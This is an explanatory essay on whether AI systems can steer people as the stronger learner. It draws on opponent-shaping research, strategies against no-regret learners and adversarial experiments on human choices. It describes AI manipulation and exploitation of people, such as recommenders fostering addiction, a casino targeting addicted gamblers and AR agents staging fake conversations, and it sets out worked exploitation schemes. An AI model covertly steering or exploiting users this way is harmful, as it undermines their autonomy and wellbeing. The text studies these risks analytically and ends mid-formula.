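# Humans as weaker learners than AI systems: modelling, computation and interaction history

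## The argument and the terms it uses

A learner is any agent, human or artificial, that changes its behaviour in response to experience. When two learners interact repeatedly, each learns partly from the other, and either may come to influence how the other changes. Most research on such pairs, in game theory and machine learning, concerns programs that play against other programs. One argument that grew out of this work is that, if an AI system is powerful enough, it is reasonable to treat a person interacting with it as the weaker learner, meaning the one that models the other less well, computes less or has less usable history. The system could then use its advantage to steer the person, which means choosing its actions for their effect on what the person will learn or do later.

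For example, a program might set maths exercises for a student, choosing the next one after each answer from a stock at several levels. When she fails three hard exercises in a row and closes the program, it learns to offer an easy one after two failures. She notices that wrong answers bring easier work, and on evenings when she is tired she gets a few wrong on purpose. Her recorded results now drop at eight o'clock, so the program begins to offer shorter sessions at that hour. After a few months, it would be hard to explain either one's behaviour without mentioning the other.

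The program's policy is the rule that sets the probability of each action in each situation, for instance a probability of 0.8 for setting an easy exercise after two failures. Its reward is a number that the designers assign to outcomes, such as one point for every topic the student passes. Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy by trial and error to increase the total reward over time. The student also has a policy in this sense, although nobody has written down her reward.

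A naive learner improves its own results while treating the other party as a fixed part of the environment. The program would be naive if it worked out which exercises suit the student as she is now but ignored how its choices change her. Two naive learners can harm each other without either planning to. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. A player scores higher in any single round by defecting, yet both score lower when both defect than when both cooperate. Sandholm and Crites found in 1996 that naive reinforcement learners tend to settle into permanent defection, as *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024) recounts. Opponent shaping, a family of methods that train an agent to influence how another agent learns, began as a remedy for this.

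### Four premises

Applied to people, the argument needs four premises.

1. The system has a better model of the person than the person has of the system. Its developers can fit a large neural network to records of human behaviour, while the person's picture of the system is far simpler.
2. The system has more computation behind each decision. It can play millions of simulated interactions and find tactics that nobody would think of. A person cannot do this, and rarely has the time or the interest to think hard about each of the day's exchanges with software.
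3. The system has more usable history. It can find patterns in a record of past exchanges much too long for anyone to read.
4. The system has a goal that steering serves.

Models, computation and history depend on one another. Nobody will sit through a million practice rounds, so developers who want a system to practise on people need a surrogate model, which is a trained model of human behaviour that stands in for real people. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan built one for their 2020 experiments. Developers train the surrogate on the interaction history, then use computation to search for a policy that does well against it. Errors in the history or the surrogate carry over into the policy. If the surrogate predicts human behaviour poorly, a longer search may only find tactics that work on the surrogate and not on people.

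Much of the computation can also happen before the system first interacts with a given person. Running a finished policy takes little computation compared with finding it, so a system that computes almost nothing during the interaction may still be using the results of a very large search.

The conclusion is that a mathematical model of the pair will be accurate enough to be useful if it gives the system foresight about the person's learning and gives the person little or none about the system's. It doesn't follow that people are naive learners, and in the strict sense they plainly aren't. The student who fails exercises on purpose is treating the program as something that learns. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, point to a research field, strategic machine learning, that studies how people change their behaviour to get a better result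 from a deployed system. They add that almost all popular platforms keep their recommender systems proprietary out of concern about such gaming. Companies would have less reason for secrecy if users couldn't influence the systems in return. The argument therefore depends on how far and how quickly people adjust to a system, compared with how far and how quickly it adjusts to them. Defending against gaming can widen this gap, because a system that models its users as strategic may end up manipulating them, as Carroll and colleagues observe.

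### From ability to harm

The first three premises describe an ability, and whether it harms anyone depends on the system's goal. Suppose the maths program's owners change its reward from topics passed to minutes of use. Its model of the student, its computing power and its records stay the same. But it may now learn that she tends to leave soon after she masters a topic, and choose exercises that keep her just short of mastery.

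Experiments with programs also show that this ability can lead to both cooperation and exploitation. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *The Sweeping Powers of Model-Free Opponent Shaping* introduces M-FOS, an algorithm that learns to shape other learners without needing a differentiable model of them, meaning a model whose response to small changes it could calculate directly. M-FOS moved its opponents towards cooperation, but it also often ended up exploiting them.

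Steering can serve a good goal. With its original reward, the maths program has an incentive to change what the student believes about fractions. Carroll and colleagues use a system of this kind as an example and remark that it would be useless if it did not act on that incentive. They define an incentive precisely with a diagram of causes and effects. A system has an incentive to control some feature of a person, such as her confidence, if a path in the diagram leads from the system's actions through that feature to its reward. In the altered program, one such path runs from the choice of exercise to the student's sense of progress, then to the minutes she stays, and then to the reward. An incentive doesn't guarantee the behaviour, because the system may lack the data or the capacity to find it, or its training may stop at a policy that is good enough.

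The goal may belong to the operator, as when an advertiser pays a platform to get a customer into a particular shop. It can also be the system's own, in the limited sense that training produced it and no designer asked for it. Carroll and colleagues describe a recommender, a program that picks what a user sees next, whose designers want only engagement. It could learn to lead people into a long video series, because people who have already watched six hours don't want to have wasted that time. A language model could also acquire a goal this way, because developers commonly train these models to win the approval of human raters, and an authoritative tone may win approval even when the answer is wrong.

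How far ahead the system counts its reward also matters, because no recommender can make someone addicted in a single step. In an example with invented numbers, a feature reduces use of the program by ten minutes today, because the student has to set it up, but adds two minutes a day for the next thirty days. A system that counts only today's minutes will reject the feature, while one that adds up the month will adopt it for a net gain of fifty minutes. Designers can try to protect the user by having the system plan as though its outputs had no effect on certain parts of the user's state, which deliberately keeps it a naive learner about those parts. But Carroll and colleagues warn that engineers who repeatedly retrain and adjust a short-sighted system, and keep whichever version earns the company most, might select for long-term steering that no version planned.

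### What "weaker" means

A weaker learner is weaker in a given interaction, which implies little about its general intelligence. Someone who knows a simple recommendation program well and opens a fresh account may be the stronger party for a while. The weaker learner does not necessarily need more examples, and people usually need fewer than AI systems do.

*Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (Griffiths, 2020) traces what is distinctive about human thinking to people's limited time, computation and means of communication. Griffiths was not writing about steering, but his account gives a reason to expect the gap that the argument describes and shows why it can exist alongside great human ability.

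People learn quickly because their time is limited. Someone who needed thousands of examples to recognise a tiger would have been unlikely to survive, and even a whole lifetime provides well under a million hours of experience. People can learn from so little because they start with good inductive biases, which are the factors other than data that shape what a learner concludes. Machines can learn with poorer biases if they have more data. AlphaGo, the program that beat one of the best human players of Go, learned from several human lifetimes of simulated play. Griffiths calculates that one person would need more than 5,000 years to speak aloud, without pausing, the text used to train GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020. Such a system can learn less from each example than the student does and still end up with a more accurate model of students than she has of programs.

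This advantage shrinks when the system must model one particular person. A system that has read the records of a million students has still seen only a handful of answers from a new one, and Griffiths lists adapting to new users among the cases where machines, too, must learn from little data. Whether knowledge of people in general carries over to an individual is therefore an empirical question, and the third premise depends heavily on the answer.

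People break problems into subgoals because limited computation prevents a single brain from searching all the way to the end. Any scrambled Rubik's cube can be solved in at most 20 moves, but listing the shortest solutions takes a gigantic table. The fastest human methods take around 50 moves and can be described in a short booklet. Go experts have called some machine play alien, which Griffiths attributes to the lack of subgoals. The program picks a move for a slight expected advantage many steps later. If a system found a way of steering people by the same kind of search, its individual steps might likewise serve no purpose that a person could recognise, which would make the steering harder to notice.

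Communication may matter most for the third premise. Developers can copy what a system has learned from one user into every other copy of it, but no one can copy the contents of a brain. The student's discoveries about the program stay with her unless she tells somebody. Griffiths treats language, teaching and writing as the means by which humans get past the limits of a single life. Users also swap tricks, and journalists investigate platforms. Sharing knowledge this way is slower than copying a file and loses more information, but an argument that compares one isolated person with a system trained on data from millions of people leaves it out.

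### Steering, persuasion, manipulation and exploitation

Steering is the broadest of these terms and carries no judgement. Carroll and colleagues sort its forms first by whether the person knows about the influence. Influence she knows about is persuasion if she meaningfully assents to it and coercion if she does not. Coercion works by leaving her only one acceptable choice. Manipulation is covert, in that the person is to some degree unaware of how the system is trying to change her behaviour, beliefs or preferences. They treat deception as a special case of manipulation, in which the deceiver intends to cause a belief it thinks is false. Manipulation can also use true statements, as when someone tells a nervous traveller about recent plane crashes to keep him off a flight.

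Besides covertness, definitions of manipulation may include an incentive to influence the person, an intent to do so and harm to the person. Scholars disagree about which of these four features are necessary. Carroll and colleagues treat an AI system as having intent if its behaviour makes sense as reasoning or planning towards an objective, without claiming that the system has a mind. Harm is at least as hard to settle, because someone has to decide what the person would have been like without the system and whether the difference is for the worse.

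Covert influence can do good. Horizontal lines painted closer and closer together before a dangerous stretch of German motorway make drivers feel they are speeding up, so they slow down. Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, cite this as an example of purportedly benign influence. They also point out that awareness comes in degrees, since people may know that something is influencing them without knowing how. The maths student, for example, agreed to let a program choose her exercises but does not know what it has inferred about her evenings.

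Covertness, which these definitions treat as a matter of degree, depends partly on how well a person models the system. Somebody with a poor model of a system will miss much of what it does to her, even if nobody hides anything. A large gap in modelling therefore makes steering more covert, and a goal the designer saw as persuasion may work as manipulation on the user.

Gabriel and colleagues describe exploitation as taking unfair advantage of another's vulnerability, which need not leave the victim worse off than before. A seller who charges a very high price to someone who badly needs water exploits him, even though the buyer may be better off for the purchase. Their AI example, taken from Keeling and Burr, is an online casino that predicts which customers are addicted from how often and how erratically they bet. It then offers those customers free bets whenever their cursor movements suggest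 that they are about to leave. Game theorists use the word more loosely, for any strategy that profits from another player's predictable mistakes. Researchers who report that an algorithm exploited its opponents usually mean it in this sense, so a claim that the algorithm's conduct was morally wrong needs a separate argument.

### Rosenberg's seven asymmetries

Rosenberg (2026), in *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation*, reaches a similar conclusion by considering glasses that add computer-generated sights and sounds to the wearer's surroundings. He lists seven ways in which a conversational agent in the glasses could have an advantage over the wearer. His argument rests on the plausibility of these advantages, and he gives no measurements of how people fare against such agents.

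Two items on the list restate the premise about history. He uses "familiarity asymmetry" to mean that the agent may hold a profile of the user's age, interests and politics, while the user knows nothing about the agent. Continuity asymmetry arises when the platform records which tactics worked on the user, but the user may meet the same system under a new face each time and believe it is a different party. Emotional asymmetry concerns how each party models the other. The agent can read the user's face and voice, but its own are fabricated, so the user forms a false model by reading them.

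The information, strategic and intelligence asymmetries he describes correspond roughly to computation and the knowledge a system stores in training. His evidence is weakest for these asymmetries. He cites DeepNash, a 2022 program that learned to bluff in the board game Stratego, but skill at bluffing under fixed rules is little evidence of skill at selling a car.

None of the four premises covers authority asymmetry. Rosenberg expects that once users believe an assistant outthinks them at nearly everything, many will defer to it without thinking for themselves. Steering users this way would require only that they believe the system is superior, even if it isn't, so it would need neither an accurate model of the user nor any search.

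Rosenberg also describes how the advantage would operate over time. A sponsor sets an "Influence Objective", and the system tries a tactic, detects the user's reaction, adjusts and tries again. In his example, a man in a coffeehouse overhears a couple at the next table praising their new car. The couple are simulations added to the room by his glasses, and they start discussing the engine when the word catches his attention. Rosenberg likens this loop to a thermostat, which holds a house near a set temperature. A thermostat shows that feedback can steer a system with hardly any model of it. But the comparison leaves out that the user, unlike a house, can also learn. If the man discovers that the couple were an advertisement, he may discount the next conversation he overhears.

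## How one learner can steer another

In some repeated games, game theorists can calculate exactly how much a player gains from knowing how another player learns. They do this by planning a whole sequence of moves against a known type of learner. Machine-learning researchers work more experimentally, training programs to influence one another's training. How far the results apply to people depends on how closely people resemble the learners studied.

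### Planning against running totals

In each of the T rounds of a repeated game, two players choose actions simultaneously and receive payoffs that depend on both choices. Suppose one player, the learner, follows a learning algorithm. Game theorists call the other player the optimizer if it knows or predicts this algorithm and plans against it.

The usual measure of a learner's success is regret, which is how much more the learner would have earned by playing the best single action in every round if the optimizer's moves had stayed the same. A no-regret algorithm ensures that regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, whatever the other player does, so regret per round shrinks towards zero.

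Several popular no-regret algorithms track the total each action would have earned so far and favour the action with the highest total. They are examples of mean-based learners, which rarely pick an action whose total is clearly below another's. Formally, a learner playing T rounds is mean-based if it picks an action with probability at most γ whenever that action's total is more than γT below another's, for some γ that shrinks towards zero as T grows.

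The optimizer's benchmark is the Stackelberg value, the most it can earn per round by committing to a strategy when the learner plays its best response and breaks ties in the optimizer's favour. The strategy may be a mix, such as playing two actions with equal probability. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) proves that an optimizer can get arbitrarily close to this value against any no-regret learner, under a mild condition that rules out redundant actions. In every round, the optimizer plays the mix that achieves the Stackelberg value, adjusted slightly so that the intended response is strictly the best one for the learner. The learner's algorithm then leads it to that response.

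They also asked whether an optimizer could earn more than this by changing its behaviour over time. It sometimes can against a mean-based learner. Their proof uses a game small enough to follow by hand. The optimizer chooses the row and the learner chooses the column. Each cell gives the optimizer's payoff and then the learner's. The 0.1 in the first cell is the square root of γ, set here to 0.01.

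| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

If the optimizer commits to playing Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is Middle, and the optimizer loses 2 points a round. If the optimizer plays Bottom half the time or less, it earns at most 0 on average, whichever column the learner picks. The Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

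The game now runs for 1,000 rounds. The optimizer plays Top for the first 500 and Bottom for the last 500, while the learner always chooses the column with the highest total. The learner's totals change as follows.

| After round | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | −500 | 0 |
| 550 | 0 | −450 | 0 |
| 750 | −200 | −250 | 0 |
| 1,000 | −450 | 0 | 0 |

Left leads throughout the first half, and the optimizer earns nothing. After the switch, Left loses a point a round, and its lead is gone by round 550. Right then leads with a total of 0, because Middle is still 450 points behind. The learner plays Right for the remaining 450 rounds, and the optimizer earns 2 points in each, for a total of 900, or 0.9 per round over the whole game. The definition also allows a mean-based learner to play either of two actions while their totals are within γT of each other, which is 10 points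 here. Doing so in the first 100 rounds could reduce the optimizer's total by up to 200 points. In longer games such losses become negligible and the average payoff approaches 1.

The learner has no regret, because it finishes with 0 points and no single column played in every round would have earned it more. Middle would have earned it a point in every round after the switch, but the learner never tries Middle because the 500 bad rounds before the switch still count against that column. The optimizer gives Middle a bad record in the first half and exploits that record in the second. It can fix this plan in advance, without watching the learner, and the same plan works against every mean-based learner.

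In the general case, Deng and colleagues treat the learner's totals as the coordinates of a point. Each move by the optimizer shifts the point in some direction, and the region it lands in determines the learner's next move. The optimizer's best plan is the path through these regions that earns it the most reward, but this path can be very hard to find.

### How a learner can protect itself

A learner can prevent this by meeting a stricter standard called no swap regret. Swap regret measures how much the learner would have gained by replacing every use of one action with another. In the example, playing Middle in every round where it played Right would have gained the learner 450 points. A learner with no swap regret could not have kept choosing Right for so long.

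A short proof shows that a learner with no swap regret holds the optimizer to the Stackelberg value. Over the rounds in which the learner played Right, the optimizer used Top and Bottom in some proportion. If Right was not the best response to that proportion, the learner would have gained by swapping it for another action, so this can happen in only a negligible share of rounds. If Right was the best response, the optimizer's average over those rounds cannot exceed the Stackelberg value, which is by definition the most that any mix can earn against a best response. The same reasoning applies to the learner's other actions.

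In some games, ordinary no-regret learning is enough to stop the optimizer from gaining anything extra. This is true when the two payoffs always add up to the same amount, because any extra gain would have to come out of the learner's total, and the no-regret guarantee limits how low that total can fall. It is also true when the learner has only two actions. The learner can then swap the first action for the second, the second for the first, or both at once, and the gain from doing both is the sum of the gains from doing each. The example needs a third column because the learner must have another action to move to besides the one it should be playing.

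These results complicate the claim that more computation and better models let one party steer another. The optimizer in the example has no more computing power than the learner needs, and a change to the learner's bookkeeping that takes fairly little computation would defeat it. Deng and colleagues point to a method from 2005 that converts any no-regret algorithm into one with no swap regret. Such a learner prevents the optimizer from gaining by changing its behaviour over time, but an optimizer that can commit to a strategy can still get the Stackelberg value, which may be very good for the optimizer and poor for the learner. In the game of chicken, for example, two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. A driver who can credibly commit to going straight will win against any opponent who responds sensibly.

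### Opponent shaping

A deep-learning agent's policy is a neural network with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. The agent learns by changing these in small steps, rather than by keeping a total for each action. An agent that uses opponent shaping therefore tries to influence the direction of another agent's next parameter changes.

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced the first method of this kind, known as LOLA. Write $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ for the two agents' parameters, and $V_1$ and $V_2$ for the total reward that each agent can expect, which depends on both sets of parameters. A naive learner changes its parameters in the direction that most increases its own reward:

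$$\theta_1 \leftarrow \theta_1 + \delta\,\nabla_{\theta_1}V_1$$

The symbol $\nabla$ stands for that direction of steepest increase, and $\delta$ sets the size of the step. LOLA adds a term:

$$\theta_1 \leftarrow \theta_1 + \delta\,\nabla_{\theta_1}V_1 + \delta\eta\,\left(\nabla_{\theta_2}V_1\right)^{\top}\nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2}V_2$$

Here $\eta$ is the size of the opponent's learning step. The factor $\nabla_{\theta_2}V_1$ measures how agent 1's reward would change if the opponent's parameters changed. The last factor, $\nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2}V_2$, measures how the opponent's next learning step would change if agent 1's parameters changed. Their product pushes agent 1 towards changes that will make the opponent learn something useful to agent 1.

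In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, for instance, agent 1 might become slightly more likely to answer cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection. This may not increase its reward immediately, so the naive update would not favour the change. But it makes cooperation more rewarding for the opponent, so the opponent's next update will move towards cooperation, which benefits agent 1.

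Foerster and colleagues used payoffs of −1 each for mutual cooperation and −2 each for mutual defection, with 0 for a lone defector and −3 for its victim. Over 50 training runs, pairs of naive learners ended up defecting almost constantly, with an average of −1.98 per round, while pairs of LOLA agents ended with −1.06. The LOLA pairs learned tit-for-tat, the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move, in 81% of runs, compared with 21% for naive pairs. When a LOLA agent played a naive learner, the LOLA agent averaged −1.28 and the naive learner −1.54. The naive learner did better than it would have with another naive learner, but it gained less than the LOLA agent.

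A LOLA agent assumes that its opponent learns naively. A second-order agent goes one level deeper and assumes that its opponent is itself using LOLA. Foerster and colleagues found no benefit from this extra level in the prisoner's dilemma. Against a LOLA agent, the second-order agent earned −1.17, whereas a LOLA agent in its place would have earned −1.04. Against a naive learner it earned −1.46, which was also worse than ordinary LOLA. Most of the benefit in this game came from modelling the other agent's learning at all. If the same were true between people and AI systems, a person who understood that a system was adapting to influence her might lose little by not following its reasoning any further. However, one game and one family of learning rules are weak evidence for that, and Foerster and colleagues expected that an adversary using a wider search could find ways to exploit LOLA.

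#### A simpler form

*Advantage Alignment Algorithms* reduces shaping to a small change in ordinary reinforcement learning. An action's advantage is how much better it does than the agent's average in the same situation. Standard methods make an action more likely if its advantage is positive. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* replaces the agent's own advantage at round t with

$$A^{*}_t = A^{1}_t + \beta\gamma\left(\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{\,t-k}A^{1}_k\right)A^{2}_t$$

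The first term is the agent's own advantage. The sum in brackets adds up its advantages in earlier rounds, giving older rounds less weight, and so measures how well the interaction has gone for it. $A^{2}_t$ is the other agent's advantage in the present round. The constant $\beta$ reflects how strongly the other agent favours actions that bring it higher rewards. The $\gamma$ in this formula discounts rewards by their distance in time and is unrelated to the γ of mean-based learners.

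Suppose that $\beta\gamma$ is 0.5, and that cooperating now would cost the agent 1 point of advantage and give the other agent 2. If the past sum is 4, the modified advantage is −1 + 0.5 × 4 × 2 = 3, and the agent becomes more likely to cooperate. If the past sum is −4, the modified advantage is −5, and the agent becomes less likely to cooperate. The agent helps others when its past interactions with them have gone well and otherwise withholds help, which helps explain why agents trained this way in the prisoner's dilemma end up playing something close to tit-for-tat.

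The derivation assumes that the other agent learns to increase its own reward and that it chooses actions with higher rewards more often. Under some technical conditions, LOLA's extra term can be rewritten as a similar product of the two agents' advantages. This term vanishes when both agents are already at a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither agent can do better by changing only its own. This kind of shaping can therefore influence which equilibrium two learners reach, but it does not push them away from one they have already reached.

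In *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, Duque, Ciuca and colleagues (2026) extended the formula to many agents by adding up the others' advantages. They tested it in a simulated economy where five companies decide how much to spend on limiting climate change and three investors decide which companies to fund. With the simulator's original settings, selfish and public-spirited agents reached nearly the same outcomes, so the researchers made climate spending 70 times as effective to create a conflict between private and common interest. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment then ended with the highest total market wealth of those compared, ahead of agents with built-in rewards for green investment.

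### Shaping between language models

LOLA needs derivatives that are impractical to compute for a large language model. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) avoids these derivatives with ShapeLLM, which, like M-FOS, learns from experience alone how to shape its opponent. Both players were copies of a small version of Google's open model Gemma 2, with about two billion parameters. Each produced one symbol per round, such as C for cooperate or D for defect.

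A training trial consisted of five episodes of 20 rounds. The opponent was a naive learner whose prompt held the rules of the game and the last pair of moves. It updated its parameters after every episode to earn more in the next. The shaper's prompt held the same information, plus a running count of every combination of moves since the trial began. Its parameters changed only at the end of the trial, to increase its reward over all five episodes. The shaper therefore had an incentive to give up reward in one episode if doing so would change how the opponent played in later ones.

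Garcia Segura and colleagues used several two-action games. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player got 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected, while a lone defector got 4 and the victim 0. In matching pennies, one player wins a point if two coins match and the other wins it if they differ. In chicken, a player who went straight while the other swerved got 3 and the swerver got 1, but both lost 5 if they crashed. In the stag hunt, players got 4 each if both hunted the stag, but a player who hunted it alone got nothing, so hunting hare was safer. They also tried a prisoner's dilemma in which the shaper got 6 for mutual cooperation. After training, each pair played 100 games. The table shows the average payoffs per round, and its last column gives the Stackelberg value for the shaper's side of each game, calculated from the game's payoffs.

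| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Shaper's opponent | Stackelberg value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 | 0 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 | 3 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 | 4 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a bonus for the shaper | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 | 1 |

In chicken and the stag hunt, the shaper earned roughly what it could have earned by credibly committing to one action. In the stag hunt, shaping also benefited the opponent, which gained as much as the shaper did.

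The first two rows are much harder to reconcile with the theory of no-regret learning. In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaped opponent earned 0.10 per round, when always defecting would have earned it at least 1. In matching pennies it earned −0.99, when tossing a fair coin would have averaged 0. A no-regret learner's payoffs would not have stayed that low for long, and because it would have had only two actions, it would also have limited the shaper to the Stackelberg value. Garcia Segura and colleagues exploited a much weaker learner than the one Deng and colleagues studied. It was a small model that remembered one round and could not reason in writing before moving.

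In the bonus game, the opponent earned 2.86, far more than it would have from mutual defection. Yet by the definition of regret, it made a mistake in almost every round, because defecting would have earned it 4 if the shaper had kept cooperating. Regret is calculated with the other player's moves held fixed, as a naive learner would assume, so it leaves out the benefit of cooperating to keep the other player cooperative.

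The training curves for the ordinary prisoner's dilemma show how the shaper came to exploit its opponent. Both players cooperated often at first. The shaper then cut its own cooperation sharply, held it steady at a level that kept the opponent cooperating, and finally let it decline until the shaper was defecting nearly all the time. When opponents started out less cooperative, the shaper had to encourage them for longer before it could exploit them.

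The researchers gave one of two naive learners a count of the moves so far in the current episode, to test whether the shaper won simply because it could see more of the past. The count did not help in the prisoner's dilemma or matching pennies. It seemed to help in chicken, where the learner with the count averaged 2.60 against 1.38. But when the researchers changed the symbols for the opponent's actions, and with them its initial habits, the learner with the count lost every time, by 1 to 3. A ShapeLLM agent facing the same opponent earned close to the maximum. More history helped only when training also gave the agent an incentive to take account of how the opponent was changing, which supports treating history and a long-term goal as separate premises of the argument.

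The study used two-by-two games between copies of one small model, with moves limited to fixed symbols. It leaves open whether shaping would be easier or harder if the models could converse, as language models normally do, and whether larger models would be harder to shape.

### What the stronger party has to know

These methods need very different amounts of information. Deng and colleagues' optimizer requires knowing the learner's payoffs and that the learner is mean-based, but not which algorithm it runs. Basic LOLA needs the opponent's payoffs, learning rule and exact parameter values, which no one could supply for a human. Advantage Alignment does not need the parameters, but it still needs the other agent's rewards to estimate that agent's advantages. ShapeLLM needs neither parameters nor a learning rule, but the shaper's prompt describes the game, and the shaper practises while its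 opponent learns.

LOLA still worked, though less well, when Foerster and colleagues removed the agents' access to each other's parameters. Each agent instead fitted a model of its opponent to the opponent's recent moves and used this model in its update. They tested this in a game where two agents, one red and one blue, collect red and blue coins. An agent gains a point for any coin it takes, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses two points. LOLA agents that could read each other's parameters picked up their own colour about 80% of the time. Agents with fitted models did so about 60% of the time, not much more often than naive learners, which collected coins indiscriminately.

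#### Unknown payoffs

Not knowing the learner's payoffs is a worse problem for the optimizer, which must then infer them by trying different mixes of actions and seeing how the learner responds. Ananthakrishnan, Dagan and Yang (2025), in *Learning Local Stackelberg Equilibria from Repeated Interactions with a Learning Agent*, explain why this is slow against a mean-based learner. The learner responds to the average of everything the optimizer has done so far, and that average changes slowly after a long history. Suppose an optimizer has played Top 1,000 times and wants to know how the learner would respond to an even mix. It must play Bottom 1,000 times to bring the average there. To then test a mix with only one-tenth Bottom, it needs another 8,000 rounds of Top.

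The slow memory that let the optimizer benefit from an old record therefore also protects the learner, because studying the learner takes many rounds. Earlier work showed that the number of rounds needed to approximate the Stackelberg value under these conditions can grow exponentially with the size of the game. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues aimed only for a strategy that no small change would improve. Their algorithm makes small adjustments to the average and detects the points where the learner's response changes. It works well on large games, but the number of rounds it needs still grows exponentially with the precision required.

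They prove that no method can avoid this. Their proof describes a game in which the optimizer's best strategy lies at the end of a chain of small regions, each with a slightly higher payoff than the one before. The optimizer doesn't know where the chain leads, so it has to move the average along it one region at a time, and each step takes longer than the last because there is more history to outweigh. An optimizer may also stop at a strategy that is only locally best and far from the best overall, although in some important games, such as those that model guards and attackers, a locally best strategy is also the best overall.

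#### Imperfect predictions

In practice an AI system would rarely start with no information about a person, since it might have predictions from a surrogate model trained on other people. Handina, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners*, studied how useful such predictions are, judging them by the payoff they lead to. An optimizer plays the strategy that would be best if the prediction were true, and its payoff against the real learner is compared with the Stackelberg value. A surrogate's predictions could be wrong about a person in many ways and still do well on this measure, as long as the errors don't affect the choice of strategy.

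With a good enough simulator, an optimizer no longer needs exponentially many interactions. If the simulator behaves like a no-regret learner and leads to a strategy within some margin of the Stackelberg value, the optimizer can get almost that close to the value after a number of interactions that grows only polynomially with the size of the game, including practice against the simulator. Large amounts of data about other people could therefore make up for how slowly an optimizer learns about one person.

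But a small prediction error can greatly reduce the optimizer's payoff if it falls on the wrong side, because steering often aims for the point at which the learner is only just willing to go along. In one example from Handina and colleagues, the optimizer does best by playing its first action two-thirds of the time, just often enough to keep the learner on the intended response. If a slightly wrong prediction leads the optimizer to play that action 70% of the time, its payoff falls from about 0.33 to 0.30 per round. If a similar error in the other direction leads it to play the action 63% of the time, the learner switches to its other action and the optimizer's payoff falls to about −3.7 per round.

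In two-by-two games, an optimizer can benefit from a good prediction and fall back on ordinary no-regret learning when the prediction is bad, because it only has to test the learner's response slightly above and slightly below the suggested mix of actions. Handina and colleagues prove that in larger games no strategy can guarantee both results against every no-regret learner. In some games, even checking whether a prediction is good enough takes about as many interactions as finding a strategy without it. A system with an unreliable model of someone must then either trust the model at some risk or spend much of the relationship testing it. Handina and colleagues do find weaker guarantees for learners that avoid regret over short stretches as well as over the whole game. In a simulation of park rangers against poachers, their method used accurate predictions and abandoned bad ones.

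### How far people resemble these learners

People don't run no-regret algorithms, and only experiments with human participants can show how well these methods work on people. But the 1,000-round game is simple enough to show how a few well-known human tendencies would affect the optimizer's profit.

In prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose under risk, losses weigh roughly twice as much as equal gains. Suppose the learner keeps running totals as before but counts every loss double. Middle now loses 2 points a round while the optimizer plays Top and regains only 1 a round while the optimizer plays Bottom. The optimizer can therefore play Top for a third of the game and Bottom for the other two-thirds before Middle catches up. Left's lead of 33 points disappears within 17 rounds of the switch, and the optimizer then collects 2 points in each of about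 650 rounds. Its average rises from 0.9 to 1.3. Doubling the losses also raises the Stackelberg value from 0 to 0.67, so the optimizer could get about half of that 1.3 without changing its behaviour over time.

In this game, a person who is averse to losses would be easier to exploit than the standard learner. In other games, loss aversion could make a person harder to exploit. If the optimizer profited while the learner kept playing Left, loss aversion would reduce the profit, because the learner would abandon Left in half the time. Using such a tendency would require knowing both that the person had it and how it worked in that situation.

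Forgetting has a larger effect. Suppose the learner counts losses normally but remembers only the last 100 rounds. After the optimizer switches to Bottom, the learner leaves Left within about 10 rounds, and Middle overtakes Right after 50. The profitable stretch lasts about 40 rounds instead of 450. To restore the old record, the optimizer would have to play Top for a long time, and it would lose more than the next switch could earn. If it switches only once, for the last 50 rounds, it earns about 80 points in the whole game, compared with 900 against a learner that never forgets.

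A short memory makes a person harder to exploit through her past, but it also makes her easier to study, because it removes the obstacle that Ananthakrishnan and colleagues describe. A system can try something new on her and see her response within a few rounds, without having to outweigh years of history. People also remember unevenly. One betrayal may count for more than a hundred ordinary exchanges, in which case neither calculation describes them well.

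People may differ most from mean-based learners in that they look for patterns. After the switch, the optimizer plays Bottom 500 times in a row. Someone who could see these moves would probably notice within a couple of dozen rounds and choose Middle, regardless of its past results. A mean-based learner can't do this because it relies on total payoffs, which don't depend on the order of past moves. The plan would work better on a person who saw only her own payoffs or paid little attention to each exchange. Both conditions are common when people deal with software.

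## The experiments that steered human choices

In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) trained programs, which they call adversaries, to steer people in three simple tasks. Each adversary acted as an optimizer, but its predictions came from recordings of human behaviour, because no theorem describes how people learn. Much of the argument about people as weaker learners relies on these experiments.

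### Building an adversary

The researchers started with records of people doing each task with no adversary present, and trained a surrogate model on them. The surrogate was a small recurrent neural network, a kind that reads a sequence one step at a time and carries forward a summary of it, called the internal state. On each trial the network received the person's last action, the reward that followed and whatever was now on the screen. It then updated its internal state and gave a probability for each action the person might take next. Training adjusted the network to minimise

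$$L(\Theta) = -\sum_{n}\sum_{t}\log \pi^{n}_{t}(a^{n}_{t})$$

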